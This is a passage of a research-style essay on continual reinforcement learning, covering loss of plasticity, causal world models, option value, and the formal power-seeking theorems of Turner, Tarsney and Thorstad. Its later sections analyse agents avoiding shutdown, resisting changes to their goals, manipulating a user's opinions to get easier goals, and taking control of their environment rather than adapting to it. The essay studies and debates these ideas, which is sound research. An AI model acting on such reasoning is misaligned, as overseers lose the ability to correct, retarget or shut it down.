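The formal definition of continual reinforcement learning starts from a set of basic behaviours, called an agent basis. This set might contain every policy that a neural network of a certain size can represent. Learning means switching between members of the basis in response to experience. An agent stops learning once it will behave like one member of the basis forever, whatever happens next. In a continual reinforcement learning problem, no optimal agent ever stops learning.

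Suppose the basis contains two behaviours, always pulling the steady lever and always pulling the uncertain one, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. If someone resets the uncertain lever only rarely, the best agent has to keep switching between them, so the problem is continual. If someone resets it before every pull, the best agent can stay with the steady lever forever. The problem is then not continual, even though the environment changes constantly, because the changes give the agent no reason to keep learning.

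Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the basis. If we add the complete rule for when to test the uncertain lever and when to leave it alone, the best agent just follows that rule, and the problem is no longer continual, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. Abel and colleagues accept this, but argue that the basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computing power determine which behaviours a designer can include.

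The researchers illustrate the definition with a grid world that has ten sets of rules and a 0.001 chance per step of switching between them. Two agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the long-term reward of each action. One agent always gave new experience the same weight, while the other gradually reduced that weight to zero. The agent that kept adjusting earned more reward, which the researchers call unsurprising. Both agents had the same exploration rate of 15%, so the experiment shows the benefit of continuing to use new experience but doesn't test whether seeking more of it helps.

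Some continual problems involve no exploration. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent labels a stream of objects and sees the correct label after each guess, whatever it guessed. If the correct labels keep changing, the agent must keep learning forever, but it never has to give anything up to get this information.

### Learning with limited computing power

Kumar and colleagues ask what an agent should learn if it runs forever, aims to maximize its average reward, and has limited computation per step. Such an agent can't keep everything it has learned, so it has to choose what to retain. They argue that forgetting information does no harm if it never becomes useful again, and little harm if the agent can quickly relearn it.

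They tested this on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels and labels in a new way for each task. One scrambling returned every second task, and the others never recurred. An agent that could store 1,000 examples forgot old tasks much faster than one that could store a million, but their average accuracy was similar. Another agent wiped its network and memory after every task. When tasks lasted 2,000 steps, it did clearly worse than an agent that kept both. When they lasted 20,000, it did only slightly worse, because relearning took up a small part of each task. As in the skill example, relearning quickly can substitute for remembering.

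Kumar and colleagues conclude that an agent in a changing environment should never stop exploring, should look for durable information, and should learn how the environment changes. Their example works like the two levers but uses coins, and at each step there is a chance that a new coin replaces the uncertain one.

If the chance of replacement is 0.001 and the uncertain coin has just landed tails, the agent should leave it alone for a while and eventually try it again. A coin that always lands heads will stay for about 1,000 tosses on average, which is plenty of time to repay a few failed trials. If the chance is 0.999, the agent should never try it. The advice never to stop exploring therefore applies only where what the agent finds will last. (The researchers also ran simulations in which predictive sampling's advantage over Thompson sampling grew as information became less durable.)

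An agent that doesn't know the chance of replacement has to learn it before it can tell which of these policies to follow. Learning it can be worthwhile even if each coin soon disappears, because the replacement rate stays the same. Like the general skill in the first table, knowledge of how the world changes brings no direct reward from any particular coin, but it stays useful when coins are replaced.

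### Networks that lose the ability to learn

In the skill example, relearning is equally hard every time. In practice, it often gets harder for neural networks as training goes on, a problem that researchers call loss of plasticity. Plasticity is the degree to which an agent's observations can shape its behaviour, and more of it can mean less control over the agent's surroundings. A network that loses plasticity has trouble learning new skills, even if it hasn't forgotten old ones.

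In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The tasks didn't get harder, so a drop in accuracy would mean the networks were learning less well. On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and some did worse.

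The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so it had to adjust its gait. The robot walked well until the first change, then did worse and worse.

But PPO also failed when the friction stayed the same. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units became dormant. The agent's own learning changes the data it collects, so its network may have to keep adapting even in a fixed environment.

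Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline with continual backpropagation. At each step, this method gives a tiny share of the least-used units new random weights, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. In the robot experiments, they combined it with a slight penalty on large weights.

The kind of change matters as well. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that two game-playing algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, lost plasticity when they cycled through ten different Atari games. They didn't lose it when they moved through ten variants of a single game, either Freeway or Space Invaders.

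Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that abrupt change causes much of the loss of plasticity. They trained a network to memorise random labels for images of digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed suddenly, accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing within about 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed near 100%. Blending in two steps helped only partly.

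Keskin and Zeevi's sellers, by contrast, did better when change came in bursts, because old data then stayed valid for longer. But bursts force a network to make large adjustments, which seems to be what damages its ability to learn. Whether sudden change is better than gradual change therefore depends on whether outdated data or a declining ability to learn is the bigger problem for the agent.

Loss of plasticity also affects language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After each round, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight. Early rounds helped the larger models, but models of every size eventually became slower to learn it.

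The decline began later in larger models. The time before it began grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size would multiply that time by about 1.8. This trend predicts that a billion-parameter model would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare this with 2025 work by Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-parameter models became worse at learning from fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. In the Vietnamese test, though, the effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it.

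The decline didn't require change, because it also appeared in the three models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. Change did bring it on sooner. The largest of these models took 475 billion tokens to become slower than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages took turns.

Exploration may itself affect plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

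A changing environment therefore makes the ability to learn more valuable, but it doesn't ensure that training preserves that ability. Ordinary training adjusts a network to do better on its current data, and keeping spare units ready for later tasks doesn't improve that performance. In these experiments, the researchers tried to preserve the ability to learn themselves by adding fresh units, penalising large weights or smoothing out the changes.

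### What an agent must know to cope with change

An agent could avoid relearning if it already knew enough to predict how each change would affect its best choice. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned this knowledge, in the form of an approximate causal model, if its regret stays low across a large set of shifts in the environment. Regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and that of the agent's policy. A causal model predicts which variables usually go together and what would happen if something outside the system forced one of them to change.

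An invented example shows how behaviour can reveal a model. A farmer decides whether to cover a crop. Covering it gains 3 if there is a frost and loses 1 if there isn't. Someone will either force the sky to be clear, with probability p, or heat the field so that frost is impossible. The farmer knows p but not which of the two will happen. If forcing a clear sky leads to frost with probability f, then

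expected gain from covering = p(4f − 1) − (1 − p) = 4pf − 1.

The farmer should cover the crop whenever p is above 1/(4f). If a farmer who always chooses well switches to covering at p = 0.5, we can infer that f is 0.5. A farmer with the wrong idea of f would switch at the wrong point and lose money. Knowing that clear skies and frost tend to occur together isn't enough, because that doesn't establish what happens when someone forces the sky to be clear.

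Richens and Everitt's proof extends this method to all the variables that influence the agent's utility, including ones that the agent can't observe. It needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as covering a crop doesn't affect the weather. This excludes most reinforcement learning, although the researchers expect the result to extend to it.
- At least some changes to the environment alter the best decision.
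- The agent copes with every mixture of a broad class of changes to individual variables.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This strengthens the result, because an agent that must detect the shift itself needs at least as much knowledge. If the agent chooses perfectly, the model is exact in all but a few finely tuned environments. When the agent has small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion to that regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

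The theorem covers agents that cope with a shift immediately, without retraining. An agent that does badly after each change and then recovers has high regret until it recovers, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a causal model. An agent can therefore deal with change either by relearning or by knowing the causes, but if it relearns, it will do badly more often as changes become more frequent.

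Agents can need a model of the world even if the world never changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a fixed environment that the agent can fully observe. They prove that an agent which can achieve a wide range of goals with several steps must have learned the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Their method recovers a probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

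√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and an agent that never does worse than the best, the error is at most 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. So a variety of long goals can require the same kind of knowledge as a variety of environments.

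Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for agents that see only part of their environment and do well on average, but not necessarily on every task. If the tasks come from several regimes that call for different predictions, the agent must keep track in memory of which regime it is in. But it needs only the distinctions that its tasks test, so it doesn't have to track changes that never affect its choices.

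### Needing knowledge and seeking it

These theorems show that a successful agent must have a causal model, but not that it will give up reward to get one. It might learn the model from data its designers supply, or as a by-product of earning reward, without seeking capability.

The theorems don't guarantee that training will produce the model, either. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn causal relations that its training data don't reveal. In the farm example, years of weather records might be consistent with several values of f. A farmer who could experiment would then have a reason to do so only if a better estimate was worth more than the experiment cost.

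*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent can need to explore without learning to. The agents in its experiments collected items in a world that changed during a single unbroken lifetime. PPO recovered when the rewards shifted gradually, but DQN failed. When the researchers transformed what the agents saw, PPO failed completely too.

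Steinparz and colleagues then trained one network to predict the agent's next observation and another to predict its reward, and gave PPO a bonus that grew when either network made large errors. Predictions got worse after a change, so the bonus encouraged the agent to explore whatever had changed. With the bonus, PPO recovered even from severe changes. Exploration was already valuable in this environment, but the agents didn't explore enough until they were rewarded for it directly.

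### When rivals keep improving

Change can also come from competitors. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that detects credit-card fraud. Criminals change their techniques to avoid detection, so a detector that stays the same becomes less useful over time.

In competition, unlike in the skill example, an agent that doesn't invest can lose out to one that does. Suppose two equally skilled players compete for a prize of 10 in each round. Before a round, each can pay 3 to train. If only one trains, it wins the whole prize. Otherwise, they split it equally.

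| | Rival doesn't train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Player doesn't train | 5 | 0 |
| Player trains | 7 | 2 |

Training raises a player's reward by 2 whatever the rival does. The rival's training lowers that reward by 5 whether or not the player trains, so it doesn't change the gain from self-improvement. In the skill example, by contrast, change reduced only the reward of the agent that had invested. Competition can therefore keep self-improvement worthwhile even when each improvement lasts only one round. When both players train, neither gets ahead, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 5 they would have had if neither had trained.

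Whether self-improvement is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how closely matched the players are. If training costs 6, neither player should train. A player too far behind to catch up in one round gains nothing from training in that round, so it may do better to stop competing.

Some skills remain useful even as a rival improves. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) mentions a checkers program that has provably solved the game. No opponent can learn to beat it, so it has nothing to gain from further learning. The paper also mentions TD-Gammon, which became very good at backgammon by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Its opponent improved whenever it did, but the rules stayed the same, so what it learned about the game could build up. Its developers then turned off learning for competitive play. Self-play shows that a changing opponent can drive improvement, but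 the training procedure produces that improvement. TD-Gammon didn't have to choose between playing well now and practising for later.

### Systems that keep updating after release

Most deployed reinforcement-learning systems, like TD-Gammon, stop learning before release. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should keep learning if it can't reach the best policy and still receives a measure of its performance. Such a system will face changes in its surroundings and goals, as well as situations its training didn't cover.

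One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a model, record which suggestions users accept, and use that data to update the model's weights. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

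The other example is Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and keeps updating its estimates from the results. Each match moves a driver to a new place, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft estimated that the system added more than $30 million a year in revenue, and its engineers attribute the improvement to the system's ability to adapt.

These results support continued learning, but they combine the benefit of learning from real users at all with the benefit of continuing to learn from them. To separate the two, a company could run a frozen copy of the model alongside the one that keeps updating and measure how quickly the performance gap between them grows.

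People at Cursor and Lyft decided that the systems should keep learning and built the means for it, so neither example shows a system choosing to invest in itself. Cursor Tab's training objective counts only the immediate reward of each suggestion, so a suggestion earns no credit for what the developers or the model might learn from it. The language models that Jiang and colleagues trained with LaMer came closer, but their tasks stayed fixed, so the notes they wrote between attempts never went out of date. A direct test would let an agent decide when to spend effort on rewriting its notes, building tools or retraining, and would vary how quickly each became obsolete. If the skill example is a good guide, agents would invest more often as change sped up, shift towards whatever lasted longest, and stop when nothing lasted long enough to be worth the effort.

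## Do changing goals make options and resources more valuable?

In most of the cases so far, the facts changed while the agent's goal stayed the same. When the goal changes, a specialised skill can become useless even though it works as well as ever, while money or an unlocked door may still help with the new goal. Changing goals can therefore make options and resources more valuable, but only for an agent that is rewarded for meeting its later goals, learns what they are in time to act, and still has its options by then.

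### Waiting before building

Economists came to this subject by studying irreversible decisions. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) explains Arrow and Fisher's result that preserving the wilderness has an extra value if people may later learn how much it is worth, because a planner who preserves it can still develop it next year but couldn't reverse the development. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value, and it exists even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

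An example with invented numbers shows where it comes from. Building on the land earns 5 a year for two years. Left wild, the land is worth either 0 or 8 a year to visitors, with equal odds. If nobody will find out which, building at once earns 10, and waiting a year before building earns 4 + 5 = 9 on average. If a survey will reveal the land's value before the second year, a planner who has waited can keep the wilderness if it's worth 8 and build if it's worth 0. The second year then brings 6.5 on average, for a total of 10.5. The survey adds 1.5 to the value of waiting but nothing to the value of building at once, because a planner who has already built has nothing left to decide.

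The arithmetic is the same if visitors' tastes change. Suppose they value the wilderness at 4 this year and will value it at either 0 or 8 next year. A planner who serves next year's visitors, and learns their tastes before deciding, again expects 10.5 from waiting. A future change in goals therefore affects the value of keeping an option much as future information does.

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, generalized the idea. They call one position more flexible than another if an agent can reach a larger set of new positions from it at any given cost. They relate the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive. According to Graham-Tomasi, they preferred the term "variability of beliefs", meaning how much the agent's beliefs are likely to change. An agent can be very uncertain and still have no use for flexibility if it expects to be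 just as uncertain when it has to choose.

The better choice also depends on the cost of restoring built land. If that cost were below 2, the planner would do better to build at once, even with the survey coming.

### When better information doesn't favour flexibility

The rule that more information calls for more flexibility has exceptions, and Epstein (1980) found a test for when it holds. Let j(a, p) be the best expected payoff an agent can get after a first decision a, if it then has beliefs p. Better information raises the best choice of a if and only if the slope of j with respect to a is convex in p, meaning it bends upwards as beliefs change.

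The wilderness passes a version of this test. If p is the probability that the land is worth 8, the advantage of waiting over building is

max(0, 8p − 5) − 1.

At p = 0.5, the advantage of waiting over building is −1, so building is better. A survey moves p to either 0 or 1, where the advantage is −1 or 2, an average of 0.5. As p increases, the advantage stays flat and then rises, so spreading out the planner's beliefs can't lower the average advantage of waiting.

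*Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) shows that Epstein's test gives a clear answer only for a special class of payoffs. Outside that class, better information can push the first decision in either direction, depending on details such as the agent's initial beliefs. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds because they assume that an irreversible decision cannot be reversed at all. If the agent can reverse its decision at a cost that rises smoothly, the result usually fails. In Salanié and Treich's version of the forest problem, the direction of the effect depends on the third derivatives of the cost function, which are rarely known.

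They also rework Jones and Ostroy's main example, in which an investor decides how much to keep in cash before learning about future returns. If the cost of trading depends only on how much the investor trades, better information doesn't affect the first portfolio, because every trade is equally available from every starting point. Cash is useful in the original example because of limits on what people can hold. An investor can't sell an asset they don't own or buy more of it once they hold the maximum.

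Their interpretation of flexibility is surprising. Within their special class, better information favours decisions that make later mistakes more serious. For example, a planner can make the wrong choice in the second year only if the wilderness has been preserved, because building on it leaves nothing to decide. An agent that expects to be well informed has less reason to worry about mistakes, so it can accept a position where they are possible. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, likewise conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility under more uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects can intervene.

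These results suggest judging each option by what it lets an agent with changing goals do and what the agent must give up for it. The agent has the strongest reason to keep its options open when it faces a hard limit, such as a door that locks behind it.

### POWER and the goals an agent might have

The formal work on power-seeking starts from a different kind of ignorance. An outside observer doesn't know what an agent wants, and asks which actions would suit most of the things it might want. Turner and colleagues measure how well placed an agent is for goals in general with

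POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s if its reward function is R, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

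If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one permanent outcome has a POWER of 1/2. A state that offers a choice of n such outcomes has a POWER of n/(n + 1), the expected value of the highest of n rewards, so two outcomes give 2/3 and three give 3/4. Each further option therefore adds less than the one before.

Turner's essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes an agent that can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. If the agent cares only about the next step, it is equally likely to prefer candy or waiting, since each has its own random reward. If it cares a lot about the future, it prefers waiting under two thirds of reward functions, because it can reach two of the three lasting outcomes only by waiting.

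Turner and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't require uniform rewards. They take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action is favoured by "most" reward functions if at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. The theorem then needs two conditions:

- The paths open to the agent after one action must contain a copy of the paths open after the other. One set is a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns it into the other.
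- The agent must have no way to reach the states on either side except by taking the corresponding action now.

Under these conditions, the action that leaves more options open is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. It requires a match only between the places where an agent could settle permanently, so it applies to many more environments. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, while staying active lets an agent reach many places to settle, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

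These theorems don't imply that agents hoard options. Turner compares agents to consumers, who earn money to spend it. He also describes an environment with a skewed distribution of rewards in which heading for a dead end has about a 91% chance of being optimal.

The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent sees completely and a reward function that the agent knows and that never changes. They compare many agents that each have one goal, so they can't show by themselves that one agent with many successive goals would want more options.

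### Two doors

This example, with invented numbers, connects the two cases. A narrow door leads to one outcome and a wide door leads to three. Each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1. Once the agent goes through a door, it can't return.

Suppose first that the agent knows all four rewards and they never change. It goes to the best outcome, which is behind the wide door for three quarters of reward functions. Whichever door it chooses, it has no reason to care about the other outcomes. Even an agent that chooses the wide door would do just as well if the other two outcomes there disappeared.

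Suppose that new rewards replace the old ones after the agent has gone through a door, and that it sees them before picking an outcome. It expects a reward of 0.5 behind the narrow door and 0.75 behind the wide door, where it can pick the best of three outcomes. Every agent rewarded according to the new draw therefore prefers the wide door, whatever its old rewards were. It would give up as much as 0.25 of present reward to go through the wide door, so this is capability-seeking in the strict sense.

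With fixed goals, POWER is an average over agents that might exist. If the agent will instead receive a new goal on arrival and then keep it, POWER is that agent's own expected reward per step from then on. The room behind the wide door has a POWER of 0.75, so the agent expects a reward of 0.75 per step there.

The effect is intermediate when the rewards may or may not change. Suppose the agent knows its present rewards but, with probability q, new ones replace them after it has chosen a door. It prefers the wide door unless the narrow door's present reward exceeds the best of the other three by more than q/(4(1 − q)).

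| Chance that the goals change (q) | Share of agents that prefer the wide door |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 96% |
| 0.8 or more | 100% |

The premium of 0.25 depends on the agent seeing the new rewards before it chooses. An agent that has to choose without seeing them expects 0.5 behind either door, as Jones and Ostroy's account would predict. If each goal lasts L steps and the agent needs one step to discover it, the premium per step falls to 0.25(1 − 1/L), which is zero if the goals change at every step.

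The premium also depends on the options surviving. If the two extra outcomes have a probability h of disappearing together before the agent can pick, the premium is 0.25(1 − h). An agent can lose options this way even if nobody takes its resources. Turner's essay points out that banknotes would be of little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. A change that brings a new goal may also wipe out the currency, tools or contacts that the agent was saving for that goal.

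Options that last can be useful after more than one change of goals. If the goals keep changing and the agent can choose again each time, the total premium depends on the constant chance h that the extra outcomes disappear at each change. Its expected value is 0.25(1 − h)/h, which is 2.25 for h = 0.1 but only 0.25 for h = 0.5. As with skills, the value of the extra options depends on how many changes they outlast.

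### Being rewarded for later goals

So far the agent earns reward according to its new goal. Suppose instead that it cares only about its present goal and knows that a new, unrelated goal will take over after it goes through a door. Its later choice will then be random with respect to its present goal. The wide door is therefore worth the average of the three outcomes' present rewards, not the best of them, so the extra options add no value and exactly half of reward functions favour each door.

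This agent has a reason to resist the change. If its goal stayed the same, it could go to the best of the four outcomes, which is worth 0.8 on average. With the change coming, the better door is worth about 0.64 on average, so the agent would give up about 0.16 on average to keep its goal. It could also block every outcome behind the wide door except its favourite, so that its later self has no choice. A change of goals can therefore lead some agents to destroy options, even though it leads others to give something up to keep options open.

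An agent that earns reward for later goals has no such reason to resist a change of goal. But if it can influence its next goal, it may prefer one that is easy to satisfy, as Carroll and colleagues' recommender system did when it changed Bob's opinions. Keeping options open is the natural response to changing goals only if the agent can't influence what they will be.

In reinforcement learning, designers choose which case applies by deciding what the return includes. Suppose a robot chef finds out each morning what to cook. If training scores each day separately, the robot loses nothing by using the last eggs today. If the return also counts tomorrow's dish, the eggs may be worth saving, even without a specific reward for saving them. In the two-door example, an agent that gives the next task a weight of γ would give up at most 0.25γ now to keep its options open, or 0.15 if γ is 0.6. Training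 on a sequence of different tasks therefore rewards keeping options open only if present actions affect later tasks and get credit for those effects. LaMer's training similarly made information more valuable by giving early attempts credit for later success.

### How much can we predict without knowing the goals?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more general version of the idea that power is useful for most goals. He drops the assumption that goals are sums of rewards over time. In his model, an agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Its utility function is chosen at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

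How likely a random agent is to choose the wider position depends on what "wider" means. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If it extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Resources such as money or computing power come close to this second case when they help with every goal.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney also allows for relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do. For instance, the wide door offers an outcome like the one behind the narrow door, though not the same one, and two more. In general, relabelling guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power. The agent is strictly more likely to choose it if the relabelled possibilities all lie in the interior of what that position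 offers.

Tarsney argues that these results imply that an agent that can extend its abilities in every direction will accept some risk of a bad outcome to do so, if the risk is small enough. This is a reply to the objection that the results are trivial because power in this sense is close to the ability to get what one wants.

He then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. His proof uses a choice between two positions, which we can illustrate with four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each.

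| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it rules one outcome out | Expected utility if it makes one more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good (utility 1), one is bad (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good (utility 1), three are bad (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that accepts every outcome but one would rather rule out the bad outcome, while an agent that accepts only one outcome would rather make that outcome more likely. No definition of power that ranks one position above the other predicts both choices.

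Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change. Without this assumption, an agent that knows how its goals will change can rank the two positions, even though an observer who doesn't know those goals can't. Ruling out an outcome is better for the agent if more than half of its future goals will be easy to satisfy. The agent's preference depends on what it expects to want, so we can't work it out from the number of options alone.

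The limit matters less for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be useful for almost every goal, so the agent hardly needs to know which goals are coming. Tarsney thinks the argument is less informative about a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

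### Objections to counting goals

Tarsney's paper is partly a response to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out at length his objections to the argument that capable AI systems will probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

He first distinguishes what would help an agent reach a goal from what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The best reply is that a reward function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so an optimal action already takes its scruples into account. This reply preserves the logic of the theorems but makes the choice of reward functions more important. In the two-door example, an agent that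 would give up at most 0.25 for extra options will refuse the wide door if it counts the harm from opening it as a loss of more than 0.25.

Thorstad also doubts that results about avoiding shutdown or keeping options open show that agents would take power from people. Turner and colleagues offer that conclusion only as a conjecture. The example of the two doors doesn't support it, because an agent that goes through the wide door takes nothing from anyone. Tarsney agrees that power needn't be scarce. In his example, friends sharing a pizza are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

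Another objection is based on a hypothetical in which designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network the agent can never leave, made up of many harmless states such as counting different sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. It seems odd that adding harmless states could make an AI system safe. We could reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states alike, but then we could no longer count them separately, and the argument that most agents avoid shutdown depends on counting states.

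This is a strong objection to reading the number of states as a measure of probability. For an agent with changing goals, a better measure is how much the states are worth to it. A hundred Dreamland states whose rewards vary independently would be worth 0.99, but if all hundred always have the same reward, they are worth 0.5, no more than a single state. An extra option is valuable only if the agent might later want it more than the others. But applying this measure requires knowing how the goals vary, and the original theorem was meant to avoid needing that knowledge.

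Thorstad's last objection is that agents aren't motivated by the goals they would have if their rewards were rearranged. Suppose an agent has a reward of 0.9 behind the narrow door and rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 behind the wide one. In 18 of the 24 ways to arrange these rewards, the largest is behind the wide door, but this agent still goes through the narrow one. Thorstad compares this with his own attitude to robbing an old lady. He could list many rearrangements of his values that favour crimes against her, but that wouldn't make it likely that he might have had those values.

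Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They present their result as a guide for when we have no other information about the reward function, and acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. A changing environment provides a further reply, because an agent whose rewards actually get rearranged has to plan for the other arrangements. The strength of this reply depends on how widely the goals vary. A delivery robot may get a new address every hour, but it won't start being rewarded for collisions. It therefore has reason to keep its battery charged and its routes open, but not to prepare for goals it will never be given.

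### Turner's own doubts

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his essay calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", although he still considered its technical claims correct. He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning. The theorems describe agents that choose the best possible actions for a given reward function. In practice, a training algorithm uses reward to adjust an agent's behaviour, and the resulting agent may not be trying to maximise reward.

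One reply is that the pattern doesn't need optimal agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider decision-making that ranges from optimal to random, including choices informed by learning. They find that it's enough for a decision-maker to be retargetable, roughly meaning that changing a setting such as its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Krakovna and Kramár also extended the theorems to trained agents.

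This makes the result broader, but it also shows that the result has little to do with valuing options. A machine that has no goals, and just picks one of the four outcomes at random and walks to it, goes through the wide door 75% of the time. That matches the share of optimal agents that do so when goals are fixed.

The argument from changing goals assumes less about the agent's motives. If training counts reward from later goals, going through the wide door and then choosing well brings more reward, so training can reinforce it whether or not the agent thinks about reward. But training may not produce this behaviour. An untrained agent that picks outcomes at random averages a reward of 0.5 behind either door. If opening the wide door reduces reward by 0.1, this agent does worse by opening it, and training will teach it to use the narrow one. The wide door is better only if the agent already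 picks the best outcome on purpose more than 40% of the time, assuming it picks at random otherwise. Norman and Clune's agents failed in a similar way when they stopped exploring before they had learned to use what they found.

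## Do trained agents answer change by adapting or by taking control?

An agent can prepare for change by keeping its options open, but sometimes it could stop the change instead. For example, a shopkeeper whose supplier keeps changing its prices can compare prices every week or sign a fixed-price contract. Agents can learn either response through reinforcement learning, and in the experiments so far, which one they learn has depended largely on the choice of reward.

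### Tracking a change or stopping it

The earlier example, in which actions worth 1 and 0 swap with probability c per step, shows when each response is better. Suppose looking at the current arrangement subtracts 0.6 from the agent's reward, and the agent lives for a very long time. Guessing earns an average of 0.5 per step. An agent that tracks the swaps does better than guessing by looking at regular intervals. An agent that can lock the arrangement in place needs to look only once, and then earns 1 per step.

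| Chance of a swap per step (c) | Best interval between looks | Gain per step from tracking | Further gain per step from stopping the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 steps | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 6 steps | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 4 steps | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 3 steps | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | never looks | 0 | 0.50 |

The two gains add up to 0.5 in every row, so as change speeds up, the gain from the lock rises by as much as the gain from tracking falls. Fast, unpredictable change gives an agent the least reason to gather information about the current arrangement and the most reason to take control of it.

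Control also has to last long enough to be worth buying. An agent that buys the lock for 20 recovers the 20 in about 200 steps when c is 0.01 and in 40 steps when c is 0.5. If the lock breaks after 50 steps on average, it is worth buying at c = 0.5 but not at c = 0.1. An agent also cannot control many sources of change, such as the weather.

### Measuring influence in both directions

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures: plasticity, for how far an agent can adapt, and empowerment, for how far it can control. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the agent's capacity to influence what it later observes. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than a car with an empty one because it can reach more places. Plasticity is how much the agent's observations can influence its behaviour.

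Both measures use directed information, which counts the bits that flow from one sequence of events to another. From actions A to observations O over n steps, it is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A_1, …, A_i ; O_i | O_1, …, O_(i−1)), summed over i = 1 to n.

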